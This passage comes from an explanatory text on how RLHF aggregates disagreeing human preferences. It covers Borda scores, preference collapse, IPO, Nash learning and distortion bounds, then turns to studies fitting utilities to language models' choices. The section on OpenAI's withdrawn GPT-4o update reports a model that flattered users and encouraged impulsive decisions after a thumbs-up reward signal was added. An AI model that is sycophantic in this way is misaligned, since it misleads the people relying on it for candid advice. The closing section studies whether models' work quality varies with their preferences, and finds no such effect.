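The predicted ranges also help detect hidden context. The researchers calculated $r^2$, the fraction of the variation in scores that the replies explain. For the version with means and variances, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data. For the version with ten levels, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three datasets, in that order.

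A low $r^2$ is a useful warning, but like a 70/30 split, it doesn't show whether people disagree or waver. The formula also treats the two replies' scores as independent draws, although the same person judges both by the same standard.

### Broad appeal or blandness

The example at the start of this section looks like a failure if the aim is to follow the majority. But if a chatbot must give everyone the same reply, B may well be the better choice, because 49% of people put A last and nobody puts B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring compromises that no group strongly objects to over options with narrow majority support. The same property makes the AMCE sensitive to strong minorities.

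Borda can protect a minority that cares more than the majority does, but whether it does depends on which other options are in the pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the students have high incomes and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, while the poorer students badly need the information. Say 80% of the students have high incomes. If there are only two replies, one that mentions the grant and one that doesn't, the reply without the grant gets 80% of the choices and the higher score. But suppose there are ten replies, and the high-income students rank the reply about the grant one place below the other, while the low-income students rank it nine places above. The reply about the grant then gets the higher score, because 0.2 × 9 is more than 0.8 × 1.

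Borda also limits how much influence a group can gain from extreme preferences, since nobody can rank a reply above the 100th percentile. This cap can work against people with urgent needs, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that, under mild conditions on the shape of the noise distribution, Borda ranks replies by average utility if hidden context acts like independent random noise with the same distribution for every reply. This assumption is plausible for careless mistakes but less so for disagreements over values, which affect some replies much more than others.

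The classic criticism of Borda is that it rewards blandness. A reply that everyone finds acceptable can beat a distinctive one that many people love and others dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which this goes against both the majority and average utility:

| Reply | Utility for 60% of people | Utility for 30% | Utility for 10% | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
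| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.60 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |

Reply a beats every other reply by 60 to 40 and has more than twice the average utility of b, but a Bradley-Terry fit ranks b first. For the 60% who love a, it is 7 units better than b, while b is only 1 unit better than c. The Borda count counts each difference as one place in the ranking.

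## What optimisation does to a misread score

If 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, a perfectly fitted reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. Training on that small gap can produce a chatbot that gives reply A almost every time. How often it gives A depends mainly on the tilt strength $\beta$, which sets how hard training pushes toward high scores.

### How a narrow preference takes over

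Recall that training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward score minus $1/\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. For a single prompt, if the language model can represent any distribution of replies, the solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include a short proof. Multiplying the objective by $\beta$ doesn't change which policy is best, and the result can be written as

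$$\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\pi(y)} = \ln Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a divergence, which is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{\beta(r_A - r_B)}$. For a 60/40 preference, that factor is $1.5^\beta$. If the reference policy gives both replies equally often, the trained model gives them this often:

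| Tilt strength | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

The score recorded a disagreement, but at a tilt strength of 10 the model behaves as if there were almost none. Less popular replies become rare faster. If reply C from the job-advice example is added and all three replies start out equally likely, the model ends up giving C about once in 60,000 replies, although a quarter of people prefer it to A. Halpern and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for this narrowing of a model's behaviour around a few high-scoring replies.

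A tilt strength of 1 reproduces the preference shares here only because the reference policy is evenly split. If the reference policy gives A 10% of the time, the trained model gives A 14% of the time at a tilt strength of 1, 46% at 5 and 87% at 10. The penalty favours replies that the reference policy already gives often, whether or not many people like them.

Exaggerated scores have the same effect as a stronger tilt. If developers keep only the majority's choice from each panel of five raters, a 60% preference becomes a 68% preference in the training data. A tilt strength of 5 then gives a 98/2 split instead of 88/12.

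Whether the collapse to A is a mistake depends on why preferences are split. If everyone is alike and picks A 60% of the time, A is slightly better for everyone, and the chatbot should always give it. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, always giving A leaves 40% with the reply they like less. But choosing at random in proportion to the shares would do worse, because only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% would get the reply they prefer, compared with 60%. Keeping B therefore needs another justification, such as giving each view its share of the output or being able to offer B to the people who want it.

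The exponential also magnifies errors in the scores. Suppose all replies should score the same, but a reward model overrates one strange reply by one point, and the reference policy writes that reply once in 10,000 attempts. A tilt strength of 10 multiplies its odds by about 22,000, so the trained model gives it 69% of the time. RLHF therefore relies on the reward model being right about replies that rarely appear in the comparisons. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identify this assumption as one of RLHF's two main approximations.

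### When nearly everyone agrees

Pairs on which people almost all agree can make the penalty useless. As the preference share for A approaches 100%, its log-odds grow without limit. A perfect Bradley-Terry fit to a unanimous pair requires an infinite gap between the scores, which no finite penalty can offset.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a bounded score instead. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses a reply's average preference share against replies from the pool, which cannot exceed 1. Here are the results for two equally likely replies when the penalty is strong, with a tilt strength of 0.5:

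| Share who prefer A | Gap in log-odds | Model gives A, using log-odds | Model gives A, using IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 51% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 75% | 55% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 91% | 56% |
| 100% | No limit | 100% | 56% |

Real unanimity is rare, but small samples often look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all pick A about half the time. A pair with only one comparison, which is typical of reward-model data, always looks unanimous.

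Standard RLHF partly avoids the problem because reward models don't fit such data perfectly. Developers limit the size of the scores, so the gaps stay finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to keeping the trained model near the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

IPO also trains the language model directly, but for each pair it raises the log-odds of the chosen reply over the rejected one only until they are $\beta/2$ higher than under the reference policy. In a test with three possible actions and one comparison of each pair, DPO ended up always choosing the action that had won both of its comparisons, however strong the penalty was. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. In another test, DPO gave zero probability to an action that had never won. These were toy problems, and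 Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to later work.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes several newer, pessimistic variants of DPO. Their guarantees of a good result require only that the data cover the target policy, not every policy that training might reach.

IPO fixes the problem with unanimous pairs but doesn't stop a narrow preference from dominating the model's replies. Its score is a Borda score, so it ranks replies as an unconstrained Bradley-Terry fit would. A 60/40 preference becomes 73/27 at a tilt strength of 10 and 98/2 at 40.

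### A policy that no rival can beat

Nash learning from human feedback does without a score for each reply. It looks for a policy whose replies win at least half of the choices against those of any other policy. The idea comes from maximal lotteries, a voting method that Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965. Define the majority margin of one reply over another as

$$M(y,y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y).$$

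A maximal lottery is a probability distribution $p$ over replies that does at least as well as every other distribution $q$:

$$\sum_{y,y'} p(y)\,q(y')\,M(y,y') \ge 0.$$

The maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise mixes several replies. In the earlier cycle, 65% of people prefer x to y, 75% prefer y to z, and 60% prefer z to x, so the margins are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The lottery gives x 50% of the time, y 20% and z 30%. Its average margin against a rival that always gives y is 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.50 = 0, and it also ties with rivals that always give x or always give z. Reply y gets the lowest probability even though it has the highest Borda score.

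To apply this to a chatbot, engineers train a preference model that reads two replies together and predicts what share of people would prefer each. The language model then competes against versions of itself, and training makes the winning replies more likely until no rival policy has an advantage. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method, Nash learning, approximates a maximal lottery, and in their controlled experiments it followed majorities more reliably than standard RLHF. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a version of IPO that keeps collecting new comparisons during training is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm for Nash learning.

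Nash learning treats preference shares as votes. It needs no assumption about utilities and doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to fit, but it offers minorities little protection. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two replies that are almost tied. Without a penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning always give the reply that is slightly ahead, so a tiny change in opinion can reverse the result. With the penalty and two replies that start out equally likely, Nash learning gives the same result as IPO, turning a 60/40 preference into a 73/27 split at a tilt strength of 10.

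Kim and colleagues point out that moving a reply up in people's rankings can reduce its probability under maximal lotteries. The same change never lowers a reply's Borda score. Exact copies of a reply have no effect on the others, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery.

### How much welfare can be lost

Comparisons alone can't identify the reply with the highest welfare, but a method that uses only comparisons might still come close. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare it achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method guarantees at least half of the best achievable welfare.

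Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study RLHF and Nash learning under these assumptions:

- Each person's utility for a reply is between 0 and 1, and utilities are comparable between people.
- Each person picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. The number $\eta$ is the same for everyone and measures how reliably choices follow utilities.
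- The supply of comparisons is unlimited.
- The best possible policy must stay as close to the reference policy as the trained one does.

(Gölz and colleagues write $\eta$ as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the tilt strength.) If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible replies. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. Without the penalty, RLHF picks the reply with the highest Borda score, and its distortion is at most $D(\eta)^2$:

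| How often someone picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 | $\eta$ | Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The guarantees get weaker as people make fewer errors, because errors are the only sign of how strongly anyone feels.

Some loss is unavoidable, as an example for the 99% row shows. Suppose that, in a large set of replies, 19% of people value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0, while 81% value the special reply at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50/50. The special reply has an average utility of 0.19 and each of the others has 0.08, but the data don't show which one is special. A method can therefore do no better than picking at random, and with many replies it will almost always pick the wrong one.

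Nash learning meets the bound because its policy gets at least half of the choices against every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest welfare. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, the logistic curve satisfies

$$\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \le \eta\,(Lu - \ell v), \qquad L = \tfrac14, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}{\eta}.$$

Here $L$ is the slope of the curve at zero, and $\ell$ is its average slope between zero and $\eta$. Let $u$ be a person's utility for the Nash policy's reply and $v$ their utility for the best policy's reply. The left side is zero or more on average, so $L$ times the Nash policy's welfare is at least $\ell$ times the best possible welfare. The best possible welfare is therefore at most $L/\ell$ times the Nash policy's welfare, and $L/\ell$ equals $D(\eta)$.

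RLHF can do much worse once the penalty restricts where the policy can go. This example, which follows a construction by Gölz and colleagues, again uses the 99% row:

| Reply | Utility for 96% of people | Utility for 4% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

Suppose reply c makes up 99% of the pool, so nearly all comparisons involve it. Replies a and b both lose badly to c, but b gets 4.9% of the choices and a gets 4.4%, because the minority almost always picks b. The reward model therefore scores b above a. If the reference policy almost never writes c, the penalty keeps c rare, and training mainly shifts probability between a and b. It shifts probability toward b, although a is almost five times better on average and would win a direct vote with 69%.

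This kind of loss can grow exponentially as $\eta$ increases, and it has no limit if the two replies in a pair aren't drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues see this as a concern for Arena's leaderboard too, because the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

The example requires a training set full of replies that the reference policy hardly ever produces. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study RLHF with a limit on the size of the rewards. In a representative case, its distortion is roughly proportional to $\eta B$, where $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's frequency in the training set and its frequency under the reference policy. A thousandfold difference corresponds to a $B$ of only 6.9. If people compare replies from the reference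 policy, there is no mismatch, and RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

A worst-case bound is also a poor forecast of the actual loss. A distortion of 2.34 applies to the worst-case population, and where people broadly agree the loss may be close to zero. The bounds do not measure how welfare is divided between people. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time, which leaves out the errors a reward model makes in generalising from one prompt to another.

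### Guarantees for each group

All of these bounds assume that everyone gets replies from the same policy. Suppose half of users value one reply at 1 and another at 0, and the other half do the reverse. Any single policy then achieves an average utility of 0.5, but a chatbot that adapts its reply to the type of user can achieve 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that uses information about which groups each user belongs to. Developers list the groups in advance, and a user can belong to several, such as people over 60 and people who live in cities. The algorithm keeps a distribution over replies for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the distributions for that user's groups, then updates them after the user makes a single comparison. The paper proves that, with enough data, the distortion within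 every group is at most $D(\eta)$, a bound that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. If a group's members share a favourite reply and the penalty allows the model to give it, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and to measure welfare. For the worst-served group, the best welfare a single policy could achieve was on average 1.28 times what Nash learning achieved and 1.08 times what the new method achieved, so the group got roughly 78% and 93% of the best welfare. Even the loss under Nash learning is much smaller than the worst cases in the table above, but choosing among four coffees is far simpler than writing replies. If people's preferences are unrelated to their group, the new method has no advantage in the worst case.

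### Keeping the shares

A developer who wants the chatbot's output to reflect disagreement can instead use the pairwise calibrated reward models described earlier, whose votes split in the same proportions as people's, and train a separate policy on each one. Even if each policy collapses onto one reply, the collection still produces both replies.

Halpern and colleagues build the collection one model at a time. They train the first reward model on the preference shares and calculate how far its votes are from those shares. The second model learns from the remaining errors, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights of both models. They repeat the process for each later model.

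The collection can be small. If $k$ people drawn at random each cast one vote, the average squared error of their vote share is $p(1-p)/k$, or at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five people would therefore match the population's shares to within about 10 percentage points on a typical pair. Halpern and colleagues prove that small collections of reward models can be similarly accurate, and that removing models that represent extreme views reduces accuracy only slightly.

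The experiments used four datasets and started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of comparisons of Reddit summaries contain human judgments, while the fourth dataset uses scores from other models. On all four, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best single one-vote model on new prompts, and the improvement levelled off at about six. When the reward models ranked 100 replies to each of 50 prompts, their rankings differed clearly.

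A chatbot could show replies from all the resulting policies, let the user choose one, or pick one at random for each request. Random choice keeps the output varied, but in a 60/40 split it gives only 52% of people the reply they prefer. Showing both replies avoids that problem. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than reflecting the population's views.

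Pairwise calibration treats a 60/40 share as two groups with different views. If everyone is instead wavering between the two answers, the method models factions that don't exist. Developers who plan to preserve the shares therefore have a good reason to check by asking some people the same question twice.

### Favourites in proportion

Kim and colleagues aim to give each reply a probability that reflects the share of people who like it best. Picking a random person and giving their favourite would do this exactly. But comparisons don't always reveal how many people have each favourite, as these two populations show:

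| Population | Half of the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| First | x above y above z | z above y above x |
| Second | y above x above z | z above x above y |

Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, but y is nobody's favourite in the first and half the people's favourite in the second. Pairwise calibration has the same limitation, since it can match every pairwise split without matching how many people would choose each reply from a longer list.

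Comparisons do, however, limit how many people can have a given reply as their favourite. Those people will pick it over every rival, so their share can't exceed the reply's lowest preference share in any comparison. In the job-advice example, the favourite can be A for at most 60% of people, B for at most 40%, and C for at most 25%.

Kim and colleagues' algorithm works out which distributions of favourites could have produced the observed shares. It then chooses a policy consistent with those distributions, giving each reply a probability of at least a certain fraction of the share of people who like it best. The algorithm also limits what people can gain by misreporting their preferences, because only a group that includes everyone can make its favourite certain. Developers can adjust a setting to move the policy toward the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues tested the approach on recommendation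 tasks and on language models.

This method counts only first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second has no guaranteed share, even though a Borda score might put it at the top.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

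The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights of the signals, but an invented example shows how a modest addition could have a large effect. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the reference policy gives both equally often. At a tilt strength of 10, the trained model flatters less than 1% of the time. If a second signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 higher, that reply's total is now 0.1 higher than the candid one's, and the model flatters 73% of the time.

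This failure came partly from misreading a statistic. A thumbs-up rate is the share of approving clicks among users who choose to click. It measures whether they liked a reply at that moment, but using it as a reward treats it as a measure of how good the reply was for them. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it decided to release the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to trials in which users seemed to like the new model.

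The sycophancy also had causes unrelated to how anyone interpreted the clicks. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and training data, that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and such a test might have caught the problem whatever its source. OpenAI did not estimate how much each cause contributed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

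*RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF can favour immediate approval over long-term results, because people have to predict how a reply will turn out for them and the reply itself can influence that prediction. Someone who has just read confident encouragement to quit their job may sincerely rate it as good advice. Even a perfect record of such ratings, however it was averaged, would not show how the decision turned out. *RLHS* proposes simulating the consequences of a reply and collecting the feedback afterwards.

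## Utilities fitted to a language model's own choices

The cases so far involve machines that learn from people's choices. Researchers also give language models forced choices and fit utilities to the answers, to find out what values the models picked up in training. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) named this line of research and reported its most quoted result, that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

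### From 8,965 pairs to 500 utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented a model with two outcomes as "Option A" and "Option B", asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each comparison 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They tested 23 models.

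There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so an algorithm selected 8,965 of them, favouring outcomes that had similar utilities so far and few comparisons. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, the alternative to Bradley-Terry that uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. In their version, an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around a mean $\mu$, with a variance $\sigma^2$, and the higher of the two utilities wins. As in Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward models with a mean and a variance, and with $\Phi$ again standing for the cumulative normal distribution, outcome $x$ beats outcome $y$ with probability

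$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

The Thurstonian model differs from Bradley-Terry mainly in giving each outcome its own variance. A gap of 1 between two Thurstonian means predicts that the higher outcome is chosen 84% of the time if both variances are 0.5 and 69% if both are 2, whereas a gap of 1 between Bradley-Terry strengths always predicts one fixed percentage.

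The means can also rank outcomes differently from the Borda scores. Suppose outcome x has a mean of 1 and a variance of 8.5, y has a mean of 0.5, z has a mean of −1, and both y and z have a variance of 0.5. Then x beats y 57% of the time and z 75% of the time, while y beats z 93% of the time. The Borda score is 66% for x and 68% for y, although x has the higher mean and wins the direct comparison.

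### What coherent choices establish

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether one set of utilities could describe a model's choices by checking the fitted utilities on pairs of outcomes left out of the fit. GPT-4o's utilities predicted its more frequent choice for 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. GPT-4o was also decisive, choosing its preferred outcome 90.3% of the time on average. The random model averaged 58.7% rather than 50% because 20 random answers rarely split evenly. More capable models were generally more coherent, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

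Other researchers have found the same coherence. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1 about every pair of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each. The answers were 99.78% transitive, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of the choices. Many choices may have been easy, since a third of the scenarios deliberately contradict a principle of good teaching. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models on four subjects and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

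The models clearly aren't answering at random, but consistent, cycle-free choices establish only an ordinal utility. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the utilities are unique "up to monotonic transformations". The size of the gap between two outcomes' utilities is estimated from how inconsistently the model chooses between them, as it is with people. If a model picks one outcome 20 times out of 20, the answers show that the gap is large but not how large, so the distance between outcomes with very different utilities has to be estimated from chains of closer comparisons.

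Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models about lotteries, a kind of evidence that is missing for reward scores. They fitted a utility to a lottery such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" and compared it with the average of the utilities for $100 and $0. The typical difference between the two was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (a correlation of −0.87). The difference also shrank for uncertain events, such as elections, where the model had to estimate the probabilities itself.

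This supports a cardinal reading of the larger models' utilities, at least approximately. The support is weaker when the prizes are close in utility. If two prizes are only 0.4 units apart, a model that places an even lottery anywhere between them will be within 0.2 of the right answer, even if it ignores the probabilities. Lotteries between very good and very bad outcomes are a harder test.

### How to compute an exchange rate

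An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that has the same utility as a given number of units of another. For lives, the researchers begin with outcomes that contain a number, such as $N$ people from a certain country being saved from terminal illness. They fit a Thurstonian utility to each outcome, then draw a curve through the means for each country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

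To find the number $M$ of people from country $Y$ that matches $N$ people from $X$, they set the two curves equal, which gives

$$\ln M = \frac{a_X \ln N + b_X - b_Y}{a_Y}.$$

If both curves have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is

$$\frac{M}{N} = e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}.$$

With a slope of 0.5, a gap of 0.35 between the constants gives a rate of 2, and a gap of 1.15 gives a rate of 10. A modest shift in utility can therefore change the rate a lot.

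If the slopes differ, the exchange rate also depends on the number of lives. Suppose country X has a slope of 0.5 and a constant of 1, and country Y has a slope of 0.6 and a constant of 0. One person from X then has the same utility as 5.3 people from Y, but a thousand people from X have the same utility as about 1,700 from Y, a rate of only 1.7.

Exchange rates are in one respect safer than other uses of these utilities, because they don't need a cardinal scale. Stretching the scale doesn't change which outcomes have equal utility. The ten-to-one rate amounts to a prediction that GPT-4o would choose one Japanese life and ten American lives equally often, which anyone can check by asking the model. But calculating the rate relies on a fitted curve, which has to hold between the numbers in the survey and sometimes beyond them. Mazeika says that the logarithmic curves usually fit very well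 and that the team left out cases where they didn't.

Even if the curves fit perfectly, the exchange rate doesn't measure the relative value of one more life. Saving one more person when $N$ are already safe adds about $a/N$ to utility, regardless of the constant $b$. If the slopes are equal, the 101st American therefore adds as much utility as the 101st Japanese person. The ten-to-one rate then comes entirely from the constants, which capture how the model ranks an outcome about Japan against one about the United States with the same number of people.

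This distinction was easy to miss because the paper itself describes GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" American lives for Japanese ones. In October 2025, Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* summarized the result as GPT-4o valuing Nigerian lives "at roughly 20x the lives of Americans". Pirate Wires' *ai white lives dont matter* gives the same figure. Most readers would take this to mean that GPT-4o would let 19 Americans die to save one Nigerian.

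### Always answering A

At an exchange rate, by definition, the model chooses each outcome half of the time. But an even split can also come from a habit unrelated to the outcomes. When GPT-4o has no clear favourite, it often answers "A" whichever outcome comes first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answers "B". Averaging over both orders turns either habit into a 50/50 split.

Critics took this as a sign that the experiment was measuring an artefact. Mazeika and colleagues reply that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, much as a person might. As evidence, they show that the fitted utilities predict other choices better when they average over the two orders. In one of their examples, GPT-4o always answers "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It picks the money in both orders when the amount is $10,000, and it picks the car when the amount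 is $1,000.

The example shows that order doesn't override clear preferences, but the model may still have a weak preference when order decides its answer. Suppose a model answers "A" unless B is better by some minimum amount. Averaging would improve the predictions for this model too, because it cancels the bias, but the resulting 50/50 splits would include weak preferences as well as true ties. Either way, the answers only place the car's value between $1,000 and $10,000. A fitted curve would give a single price, and an exchange rate between lives can be just as falsely precise.

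A more direct way to detect indifference is to let the model express it. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from different countries. GPT-4o consistently rated the lives as equal on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but a hierarchy of countries appeared on a four-point scale with no midpoint. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer questions about their preferences with "equal preference" or "depends", and these options made up between 48% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model.

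As with the equality option in surveys about self-driving cars, the two formats may measure different things. Developers train chatbots to say that all lives are equal, so a neutral answer could be a learned formula that hides a real bias. Alternatively, the hierarchy could come from a slight preference that only matters when a model has to break a tie. Such a preference could make a model choose one Japanese person over one American, but it wouldn't make a model that cares about numbers choose one Japanese person over five Americans.

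### A choice or a piece of news

The models may have been answering a different question. The prompt calls the options "observations about the state of the world" and doesn't say that choosing one prevents the other. A critic who reran the experiments with the published code suspected that the models were judging which option would be better news.

The critic used malaria to illustrate the difference. News that a Nigerian has recovered from malaria is good, but the same news about an American is less clearly good because it suggests that malaria is spreading in the United States. Someone could prefer the first piece of news while valuing the two lives equally.

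The critic then reworded the options so that each one stated both consequences. For example, one option might be that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and the other that 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die. This greatly reduced the differences in GPT-4o's answers:

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Both consequences stated |
|---|---|---|
| Americans per Japanese person | 6.2 | 1.7 |
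| Americans per Nigerian | about 12 | about 2 |
| Christians per atheist | 5.9 | 1.4 |

Japan still ranked below Nigeria and above the United States, so the order survived even though the rates did not.

Mazeika replied that the team had meant to ask about states of the world relative to an assumed baseline, and agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether the options were mutually exclusive. He would expect the new wording to produce somewhat different utilities because it describes different states of the world. He also argued that the malaria problem doesn't arise because terminal illness occurs everywhere, and that the phrase "who would otherwise die" already made the choice clear. The critic questioned whether the published figure came from prompts with that phrase. Either way, if the original question had been clear, stating both consequences should not have lowered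 the rates so much.

In the same discussion, Mazeika reported that exchange rates come much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. He compared this to the difference between people's quick and considered judgments, and agreed that the models have no single utility function. He gave no figures, but if the result holds, the ten-to-one rate describes GPT-4o's immediate answers and may not describe the answers a model would give after reasoning.

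The version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 still reports the ten-to-one rate but moves the section on exchange rates to an appendix. It also lists the unstated baseline as a limitation. A model that believes cancer has already been cured, for example, might give a low utility to the news of a cure. Mazeika and colleagues say they found little distortion from this in practice.

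### The task around the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities depend on superficial features of the prompt. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and put the questions after long logs of unrelated software work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared these choices with the models' answers to the question alone. The models could reason briefly before choosing. Across more than 1.2 million choices, including a separate study of countries, changing the task affected the results far more than paraphrasing did. The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but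 exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47.

These findings are compatible. With a slope of 0.5, a change of only 0.45 units in the gap between two curves multiplies the exchange rate by 2.47. GPT-4o's utilities run from about −3 to 3, so the correlation across hundreds of varied outcomes could stay high despite many such shifts. Exchange rates can therefore be unstable even when a high correlation gives good evidence that the broad ranking is stable.

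The bare question isn't a neutral baseline either. In the study of countries, which asked about traits such as culture and "vibes", all five models favored richer countries more under the bare question than on average across the five contexts. An audit using only the bare question would therefore have overstated this bias for most other uses.

### Choosing an outcome and working for it

Many safety concerns about these utilities assume that the utilities influence what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utilities also predict answers to open-ended questions, but the choices were hypothetical.

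Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects the quality of its work. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which text was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

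In 8,400 comparisons, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, leaving out ties, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Comparison | Win rate for the first |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome or low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort or no plea | 76.8% |
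| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The plea for effort produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect it. The researchers wrote in an online summary that they had found no improvement from a strongly worded prompt on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, so they picked tasks where such a prompt did improve the results. The tasks are therefore a sensitive test, but the 76.8% is not typical of language models' work in general.

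Neither larger utility gaps nor letting the models reason before writing essays made a difference. Some readers suggested that the models had recognised the competition as fictional. The researchers replied that harmful outcomes lowered essay quality in the same fictional setting. But developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, so the drop could be a learned response to harmful content rather than a sign that the models took the promises seriously.

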